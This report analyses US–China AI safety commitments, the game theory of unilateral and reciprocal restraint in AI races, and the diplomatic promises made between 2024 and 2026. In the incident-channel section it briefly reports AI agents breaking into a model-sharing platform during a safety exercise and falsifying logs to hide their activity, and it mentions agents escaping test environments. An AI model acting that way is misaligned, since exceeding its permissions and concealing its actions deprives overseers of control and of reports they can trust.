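# Reciprocity and unilateral restraint in US–China AI safety commitments

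## What would it mean to accept AI safety limits that a rival does not share?

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments treat leadership in the field as a source of economic and military power. Researchers in both countries warn that these systems could help attackers break into computer networks, help amateurs make biological weapons, or escape their developers' control. Because of these dangers, a state or company may accept a safety limit, which is a rule or promise not to do something it could otherwise do with AI, such as training a larger model, selling one, or building one into a weapon. Unilateral restraint means accepting a limit whether or not the rival does the same. The side that holds back may lose customers, months of progress or, in the scenarios that most worry planners,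 a military advantage it cannot win back.

Much of the argument concerns two technologies that developers are still pursuing: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most economically and militarily useful mental work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. An "AI race" usually means a race to one of these, on the theory that the first to arrive gains a lasting advantage. The standard objection to stopping alone follows from that theory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which argued that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". As evidence, the institute pointed to the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had just announced a roadmap towards superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

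### One government holds back a model

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government put export controls on both, after officials learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred foreign nationals inside and outside the country, and that the company cut off everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, attributes the order to the Commerce Department. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the administration had earlier failed to persuade Anthropic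 to pause the release. The controls ended on 30 June.

The order did not bind Chinese companies. AI Central's newsletter *Investor and Informant* (2026) reports that Zhipu announced its GLM-5.2 model within a day and presented the ban as proof that foreign customers could not rely on American models. It also reports that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released a coding model the same day, and that Zhipu's shares closed 33 percent higher the next Monday. Anthropic later tested other models on the task that had alarmed officials and reported that several, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is correct, Washington spent eighteen days withholding one particular behaviour that a Chinese model already supplied.

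The case is imperfect because the order was short, it stopped sales but not research, and nobody presented it as an invitation for Beijing to do the same. But it raises the problem discussed below, that the side that holds back gives something up and the danger may remain anyway.

### Four ways to hold back

If Washington had wanted the restriction to last, it could have held the model back indefinitely, whatever Zhipu or Moonshot did. Such unconditional unilateral restraint requires no talks or inspectors, but it gives the rival little reason to follow, since the rival benefits whether or not it does the same.

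Washington could instead have made a conditional commitment, a promise to accept the limit if, or for as long as, China does too. The promise lapses if China refuses, so Washington's losses are limited to the period before it notices. But someone has to judge whether the other side has met the condition, and if each government waits for the other to start, neither may accept the limit for a long time.

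Reciprocal restraint, in which each side keeps limits because the other does, ranges from informal matched restraint to a verified treaty. Informal restraint requires no signed agreement, as each side keeps a limit because it sees the other keeping one. It can begin quickly, but a misread signal can end it just as quickly. A verified treaty has written limits and an agreed means of checking them. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) take as their precedent New START, the nuclear treaty under which the United States and Russia accepted transparency and verification measures. They concede that those measures broke down amid the war in Ukraine.

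### Limits on development and limits on use

The activity a limit restricts matters as much as the terms on which a state accepts it. A limit on development restricts building more capable systems, for example by capping the size of training runs. A limit on use restricts what anyone may do with a finished system, and the usual example is a rule that no AI may decide to launch nuclear weapons. Because the race is for capability, a development limit almost by definition sets a state back, whereas keeping a human in the nuclear chain of command does not slow its AI laboratories.

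Officials already rely on this distinction. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation. He added that this had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, and in the same interview he insisted that American laboratories keep their lead. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of China's Tsinghua University similarly argues that the two countries should separate the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities, starting with narrow steps such as technical exchanges on safety testing and channels for reporting AI incidents.

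The distinction is useful but imprecise. Some limits on use would require a state to give up a large advantage. In one scenario from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic dilemmas for testing AI models, a defence minister's country would gain a decisive edge in the air by building autonomous strike drones while its rival abstained. A ban on commercial release, like the one in June, falls somewhere in between, because it reduces revenue but lets research continue. Even a limit that requires little sacrifice may be hard to verify. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need intrusive access to a state's military and economic secrets. They prefer rules that make military systems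 recognisable, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks.

### Why a sincere promise may not be credible

A commitment is credible if the other side has reason to expect it will be kept. Even a sincere promise may not be credible. A president may promise to stop training models above some threshold and intend to do so, but if intelligence services report a year later that the rival is close to a breakthrough, keeping the promise will look reckless. There may also be a new president by then. Roussel and colleagues point out that American parties compete on a four-year cycle, which can pull policy away from the country's long-term interest. The rival trusts the promise less because it knows all this when the promise is made.

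A country that accepts limits also cannot easily see whether its rival is complying. Goldstein and Salib expect that even under a nominal agreement, each country would worry that the other was racing in secret. Inspections can reduce this uncertainty, as can costly signals, which are actions that would be too burdensome for a party with other intentions. But how uncertain each country is to begin with depends on whether the other would gain by breaking its word.

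### Two games with different answers

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, models two countries that each choose either a normal pace or an accelerated one that skimps on safety. The first to reach AGI receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that holds back alone has a lower chance, x. If either country accelerates, both lose c, the shared harm from a possible disaster.

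The table below uses the illustrative values A = 12, B = 2 and x = 0.2, with a small disaster cost, c = 1. Each cell gives the expected payoffs, the American one first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 7, 7 | 3, 9 |
| **US races** | 9, 3 | 6, 6 |

The choice between racing and holding back is a prisoner's dilemma. If China holds back, the United States gets 9 by racing and 7 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 6 by racing and 3 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and China reasons the same way, so both race and get 6 when they could have had 7 by both holding back.

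Now raise the disaster cost to c = 4 and leave the rest alone.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 7, 7 | 0, 6 |
| **US races** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's parable of hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own. If the United States expects China to race, it still does better by racing, with a payoff of 3 rather than 0. But if it expects China to hold back, it now does better by holding back too, with 7 rather than 6. The game has two stable outcomes (both hold back, or both race), and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do.

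In the RAND model, the expected gain from racing, before subtracting the expected cost of disaster, is (0.5 − x)(A − B), which here equals 0.3 × 10, or 3. If the disaster cost c is below 3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is above 3, the game is a stag hunt. In the stag hunt, a country does better by holding back only if it puts the chance of its rival doing the same at 3/c or higher. That threshold is three in four at c = 4 and one in ten at c = 30. In the prisoner's dilemma, 3/c exceeds one, so no amount of trust is enough in a single round, and the payoffs themselves have to change. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) doubt that any realistic commitment could change them once a state believes its survival is at stake. They base their hope for restraint on the claim that a race to superintelligence is already dangerous enough to be a stag hunt.

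Raising the value of winning makes the game more like a prisoner's dilemma (the second table becomes one again if A rises from 12 to 22), while raising the shared risk of disaster makes it less like one. The effect of making second place worse is harder to determine. In the RAND formula, it widens the gap between A and B and strengthens the incentive to race. Goldstein and Salib draw nearly the opposite lesson from a footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who is half a mile from the finish should run if the opponent is still ten miles away, but two runners at the starting line should call the race off if they can. The two accounts differ because RAND's cautious countries still race, only more slowly, so one of them still comes second, whereas the runners cancel the race and neither loses. An agreement that only slows both sides would therefore not reduce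 the fear of losing.

The RAND result also depends on the assumption that the full disaster cost applies as soon as one country accelerates, so restraint by the other does nothing to reduce the risk. Roussel and colleagues instead assume that the risk depends on how careful the winner is. In their model, a country that fears disaster enough will pause even while its rival races.

A bleaker possibility is what game theorists call deadlock, in which both sides prefer mutual recklessness to mutual restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs of this kind in each round, with two reckless players earning 2 each and two careful ones earning 1 each. Over a whole race, the careful pair earns 59 each and the reckless pair earns 68 each, reduced in proportion to the chance of ruin. Caution therefore pays more once that chance exceeds about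 13 percent. Under these payoffs, a leader who thinks the risk is lower than that has no reason to negotiate mutual restraint.

### Which game are the United States and China playing?

Babic and Wong (2026) argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that AI competition is a stag hunt. One country's use of a model does not use it up for another, as the Chinese company DeepSeek's freely downloadable models show, so both can gain from commercial development and from preventing mistakes such as an escalation that begins with an overestimated threat. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and prominent critic of the race, disagrees. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that it is "a classic prisoner's dilemma" in which neither side wants to brake first, though he too wants a mutual agreement. According to Abraham and colleagues, the two countries are caught in a prisoner's dilemma if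 both governments judge that the benefits of being first outweigh the risks.

Babic and Wong are persuasive about trade and accident prevention, but less so about military supremacy, which two countries cannot share. The answer may also depend on the limit. *GT-HarmBench* matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, and the two governments could well be in both games at once.

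In either case, leaders act on the payoffs they believe they face. President Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026), which suggests that he puts A high and c low. China's beliefs are harder to read. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China's public statements and actions do not clearly suggest it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but that it could feel compelled to try if the story of a race takes hold. The Alibaba roadmap suggests that China is already trying, although it is one company's plan. Xiao objects to the language of a race on similar grounds, because it leads each government to read the other's precautions as offensive moves. In a stag hunt,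 that suspicion can be enough to cause a race.

### States and companies

The tables greatly simplify the race by treating each country as a single player. Companies also race one another within each country. American developers who fear being undercut by a careless competitor have a government that can bind them all, while no comparable authority can bind both countries. The June order was one use of that power. Two weeks later, Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve access customer by customer. After its own shutdown, Anthropic asked for rules that apply equally to every leading developer, as a company in a prisoner's dilemma should.

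No such authority stands above Washington and Beijing. The US government does obstruct Chinese companies. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, which an American licensing rule of November 2026 targets. But China has not agreed to these restrictions, and they give Chinese developers no reason to be careful with the computing power they still have.

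The gap between the levels also affects domestic politics. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a view common to both American parties, that the country must not lose to China and that regulation must therefore not hamper American companies. A government that could bind its own developers chooses not to because it cannot bind those in other countries. Vaynman and Volpe would address both levels together through an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies jointly enforce standards for military AI. Companies would comply because those outside the cartel would lose access to lucrative markets.

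## What have the United States and China promised each other on AI?

American and Chinese presidents have discussed AI at four meetings since November 2024, and each meeting produced some kind of promise. None of these promises is a treaty or gives either government the right to inspect anything. What they commit each government to therefore depends largely on the wording, and on whether both governments use the same wording.

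### Human control of nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House announced this, and the Chinese government included it in its summary of the meeting. A state that kept this promise could not build a system that launches nuclear weapons on its own. The two presidents also called for care in developing military AI, without ruling anything out.

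Neither government defined human control. Giving an officer two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation would arguably satisfy the wording, as would a president relying on AI to interpret a radar warning. The two countries also cannot look inside each other's nuclear command to check whether a human makes the decision.

Washington gave up very little in Lima because it had already made the same promise in 2022, alongside Britain and France. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to match it. The Lima statement is therefore a small example of a rival matching unilateral restraint, although neither side seems to have wanted the freedom it gave up. Some suspicion remains, and in May Beijing Review (2026), a Chinese state weekly, warned that some Americans wanted to develop nuclear-capable autonomous systems and deploy them in the Asia-Pacific.

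### An agreement to talk

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's official list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), includes 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and two new boards for trade and investment, but nothing on AI. On 19 May, in answer to a reporter's question, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to open a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, noted that he was confirming earlier remarks by Bessent, so both governments have acknowledged the agreement.

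An agreement to talk prohibits nothing, so the only thing anyone can check is whether the talks take place, and these did. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials were planning the first AI dialogue of the Trump administration. Biden's officials had held one round with their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024. On 20 September, the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. They mostly discussed trade. The official Chinese account, published as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI and gives no details. Four days later, Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that the two countries had just held their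 first AI dialogue.

### A channel for reporting incidents

Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the first AI promises of Trump's presidency that appear in both governments' lists of results. The seventh item on the Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), announces a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a next exchange in November and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), contains the same commitments in almost the same words.

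The main difference is over vocabulary. According to the White House, the two presidents agreed to say "super intelligence" (SI) instead of AI, because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The Chinese text still uses "AI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that when journalists asked about the term, China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording". The ministry did not confirm that Xi had agreed to anything. The disagreement is harmless, but it shows that China may not have agreed to a position that the United States announces as joint.

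It is much less clear how the incident channel would work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that the governments had not explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Several specialists suggested details in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, an article by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said one likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) breaking into websites in either country. In July, for example, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate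 on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks, and argued that anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

Triolo also explained that each government would first need a domestic rule requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, because it cannot share incidents it doesn't know about. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. Even then, neither could easily discover that the other had concealed an incident. Both would have a reason to conceal them, since a rival that learns an agent escaped its test environment also learns how capable the agent is. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how it protects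 sensitive information.

In September the two governments agreed to establish a channel, but by November the promise looked weaker. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement in principle to explore a notification mechanism, and called its scope and operation unclear. Bessent was more confident in a speech in New York on 10 November, where he said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. Such an exchange would be useful to both countries' safety researchers, but it would not oblige anyone to run the tests or to withhold a model that failed them.

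The September summit also added urgency to a planned memorandum between the two militaries on crisis communication. The memorandum could help in a crisis caused by an AI system, though neither government has presented it as an AI agreement.

### Different accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. This time the accounts hardly overlap. In the Chinese account, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) took from Xinhua, Xi urged closer coordination against AI's safety risks and called for AI to remain under human control. That account does not mention an agreement on military decisions.

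Bessent announced that agreement the next day, but it appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He said in one sentence that humans would be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and in another that they would be involved before any major military operation begins. The difference matters for the weapons both countries are building. The second version would allow a commander to order an attack in which a swarm of drones picks its own targets, while the first probably would not.

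Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI so it can make decisions faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends unless someone defines which decisions humans must make. The promise would then have almost no practical effect, even if it were technically kept. Outside observers would struggle to detect this, because from a distance a strike that a person ordered looks the same as one that a person merely approved.

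Trump made a broader claim at the White House on 20 November, telling reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, noted that he did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Days earlier, in Shenzhen, he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) had contrasted the two leaders' approaches. Trump may have changed his mind, since he was under pressure at home over a growing number of technology outages. But without specific terms the promise cannot be broken, and China has no reason to rely on it for now.

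### What each government says about slowing down

Until now, Trump has fairly consistently played down the need to slow AI development. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Before Xi's visit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports both this and Xi's more measured remark at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Bessent accepts that the two countries share risks, but he treats the American lead as a safety measure in itself. In a November interview with CNBC, he called that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers use in cyberattacks,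 The Straits Times reported. On that view, slowing down unilaterally would make the United States less safe.

The Chinese government has avoided saying whether it would agree to a mutual slowdown in AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to advance more slowly, and the heads of other American companies voiced support. Guo, the foreign ministry spokesman, responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance, and that all countries should promote open and inclusive AI development.

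State media have been blunter. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who believe that American companies calling for a slowdown and American officials rejecting one both want to contain China. "No company will actually slow down," said Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." There is some evidence for this suspicion, since Amodei combined his appeal with a call for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. A Chinese official could reasonably read that as a proposal to slow AI development only after securing America's lead. Still, a proposal that serves its author's interests can also reduce a real danger, and Qi's experts say little about the danger.

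Another Chinese commentator, the director of a cyberspace governance institute at Fudan University in Shanghai, is more open to a deal. In an opinion article for Global Times, he argued that Cold War arms control worked because each side recognised the other's legitimate security interests and accepted "reciprocal constraints". He thinks those principles apply to AI, but he objects to using the language of arms control to limit China alone, which he argued would write the present technological gap into international rules. He wrote that China will not give up its right to develop advanced technologies. He suggests beginning with incident reporting, tests for agents that exceed their permissions, emergency communication and human control over critical systems.

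The scholar's list is close to the one Bessent gave in New York, though a scholar's article is not government policy, even in a state newspaper. Neither man proposed a limit on how capable an AI system may become. A June commentary in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, similarly argued that AI should remain an area where competition and cooperation coexist, the South China Morning Post reported. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

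### Does China have no comparable restrictions?

Chinese AI companies face binding rules, some stricter than anything in American law, and China adopted them without asking the United States to do the same. American opponents of regulation still often argue that Chinese companies face no comparable restrictions. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, made a related argument in September when he said that a moratorium on development would make the United States lose its edge over China.

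China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect in August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent unlawful content, including discrimination and incitement to subvert the state. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The accompanying 2024 technical standard lists 31 kinds of risk and requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of test questions it should not answer. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the national registration.

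These rules can delay a product. Baidu, the Chinese search company, unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until the end of August, after receiving approval. OpenAI had released ChatGPT to the American public in November 2022 without seeking approval.

Since September 2025, providers have also had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden markers in the files. Rules on human-like services, such as artificial companions, followed in July 2026. The December 2025 draft of these rules would have required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine, and to have a person take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide.

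Almost none of this addresses the dangers people fear from the most advanced systems. The 2023 measures do not cover models that a developer does not offer to the Chinese public, so a developer can train a system of any size and use it internally without a security assessment. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which experts revised in 2025, discusses loss of control and AI assistance with biological weapons, but it is guidance and carries no penalties.

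American state law has nearly the opposite emphasis. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evade their developer's control. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but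 requires reports within 72 hours.

Neither state's law limits how capable a model may be, and California's does not require approval before release. The future of both laws is also uncertain, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. At the federal level, his administration has relied on a voluntary accord with the companies. This split between state and federal rules also affects the incident channel, because California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, while it was the federal government that promised to notify Beijing.

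So the claim about China is wrong if it means that Chinese companies operate freely, but close to right if it means that no binding Chinese rule addresses catastrophic risks from advanced models. Both countries have accepted limits without reciprocity, but for domestic reasons. Beijing wants to control what its citizens read, and California wants warning of disasters. A government can keep such rules whatever its rival does because it values the result for its own sake and the rules do little to slow the development of more capable systems.

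### How many of the promises limit development?

The promises between the two governments can be sorted by what they restrict and by who has put them in writing.

| Promise | Kind | In an official text from |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Limit on use | Both governments |
| AI dialogue (May and September 2026) | Exchange of information | Both governments |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Exchange of information | Both governments |
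| Humans in major military decisions (November 2026) | Limit on use | Neither government |
| "Joint guardrails" (November 2026) | Not specified | Neither government |

Two of the five promises limit use, two provide for an exchange of information, and none is known to limit development. Neither country has promised to train a smaller model, delay a release or stop short of any level of capability. The joint guardrails could become the first promise to limit development, but Trump's objections to regulation make a rule on use or another exchange of information more likely. He and Xi intend to meet again in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that a key measure of success would be whether the two sides can turn their leaders' existing agreements into working arrangements. For the incident channel, that would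 mean deciding what counts as an incident.

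## When do race models predict that a competitor will hold back?

A competitor might slow down without having promised to, if doing so serves its own interest. Researchers study when this would happen using race models, which are mathematical models of competitors who choose between speed and safety while each tries to be ahead. In the RAND model, two equal countries choose once, and whether they hold back depends on how much they fear a disaster and what each expects the other to do. Real competitors are rarely equal, and they can change course when they see what the other is doing. Models that include a lead or a chance to respond make considerably different predictions.

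### How much safety can the leader afford?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, for building AI and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

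A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. The follower would then win, and its AI would work with a probability of just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The follower therefore undercuts the leader if

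s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e.

So the leader can raise its safety level to Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, before the follower finds it worthwhile to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2, the follower must accept 0.2 less safety than the leader to catch up. When enmity is 0.8, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.25 before the follower gains by undercutting it, which leaves a 75 percent chance of disaster. (At 0.25, the follower's expected payoff is 0.05 whether it undercuts or not.) When enmity is 0.4, the limit rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent. When enmity is 0.2 or below, the leader can be completely safe. Doubling the lead raises the limit as much as halving the enmity. If two hostile teams are exactly level, neither takes any precautions.

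The leader in this model would be careful if the follower were not willing to take risks. But in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

### Does it help to know how strong the rival is?

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is usually more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. They compared teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

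For two teams with the maximum enmity of 1 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give a chance of disaster of zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. A team that knows neither capability would improve its odds of winning only slightly by cutting precautions, so it doesn't cut them. But if the teams learn that they are almost level, a small cut could decide the race, and the leader has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead. If they learn that they are far apart, the leader can keep more of its precautions, but in this example the added risk from close races outweighs the reduction from lopsided ones.

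In the model, it is always safest for teams to know nothing about capabilities, including their own, but knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent when both teams know both capabilities and 78 percent when each knows only its own. With five teams instead of two in the first example, the chance of disaster when teams know nothing rises from zero to 60 percent. This suggests that rivalry among companies could undo restraint between their governments.

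*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies a similar approach to states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. It also finds that information has opposing effects, since states compete less when they discover a wide gap but have more reason to compete when they discover a narrow one. The paper adds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. American and Chinese planners fear that superintelligence will work roughly this way. If they are right, publishing a test that shows the two countries nearly level could make the race more dangerous.

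Complete ignorance is not a realistic policy, because companies publish their test results to attract customers. The models above also have only one round, so a team can use what it learns about its rival to choose its own safety level, but it cannot threaten to respond later.

### What changes when the rival can respond?

Suppose two countries play a prisoner's dilemma in every period. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. In a single round, both race. If the game continues, each can hold back while threatening to race forever once the other does. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

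Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value of a payoff in the next period relative to the same payoff now. A country that always holds back gets 3 per period. One that cheats gets 5 once and 1 from then on, which is equivalent to a steady 5 − 4δ per period. Cheating brings no gain if 5 − 4δ is at most 3, so restraint can hold if δ is at least 0.5.

Now suppose that cheating goes unseen for six periods. The cheater collects 5 in each of those periods before the punishment begins, so the condition for restraint becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ⁶, which requires a discount factor of at least about 0.89. The two countries have to care much more about the future, even though the payoffs are the same.

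The discount factor also reflects the chance that the race will continue. Suppose the two countries are perfectly patient but believe the race may end for good in any period. Restraint then holds if the chance of it ending is at most 50 percent per period when each detects cheating immediately, or about 11 percent when detection takes six periods. An agreement is therefore weakest when both sides think superintelligence is near, which is when they would most need one. If both knew exactly which period would be the last, neither could threaten to retaliate after it. Both would race in that period, so the threat of retaliation would not deter racing in the period before, and so on back to the start.

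A grim trigger has two other weaknesses. It responds to a false alarm as it would to real cheating, so one mistaken intelligence report could end restraint permanently. And even if the conditions for restraint hold, racing from the beginning is also stable, because neither country gains by being the only one to hold back.

### A race against a moving safety threshold

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs in every period. But in AI development, progress accumulates, safety research advances, and a large enough disaster would end the game. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models all three. Fudenberg and Koh wrote it after Amodei's September appeal for pacing, which means deliberately developing AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. The players are two profit-maximising firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might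 also apply to the United States and China.

Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents how capable a system the world can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Only while the more capable firm is above the threshold do both firms face the same continuous risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk comes from existing capabilities, so a firm above the threshold remains dangerous even while it pauses.

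Fudenberg and Koh focus on two strategies, racing and pacing. A racing firm always goes at full speed. A pacing firm races when it is behind until it catches up, but when it is ahead it stops at a suitable point and waits for its rival or the safety threshold. Once pacing firms are level and on the threshold, they advance together at speed g.

In this illustration, g is 0.5, time is in years, and each firm discounts future profits at a rate of r = 0.15. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of α = 0.3, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of β = 0.2. If two firms start level on the threshold and pace forever, each receives 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10 times its current annual profit. If they race forever, each receives 1/(0.05 + λ) times that profit, where λ is the hazard, assumed to be the same at any distance above the threshold. Both firms therefore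 do better if they both pace than if they both race when the hazard is above 0.05, which is about a 5 percent chance of disaster per year.

| Hazard | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Which strategy can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 14.3 | Racing |
| 0.06 | 10 | 9.1 | Either |
| 0.10 | 10 | 6.7 | Either |
| 0.20 | 10 | 4.0 | Pacing |

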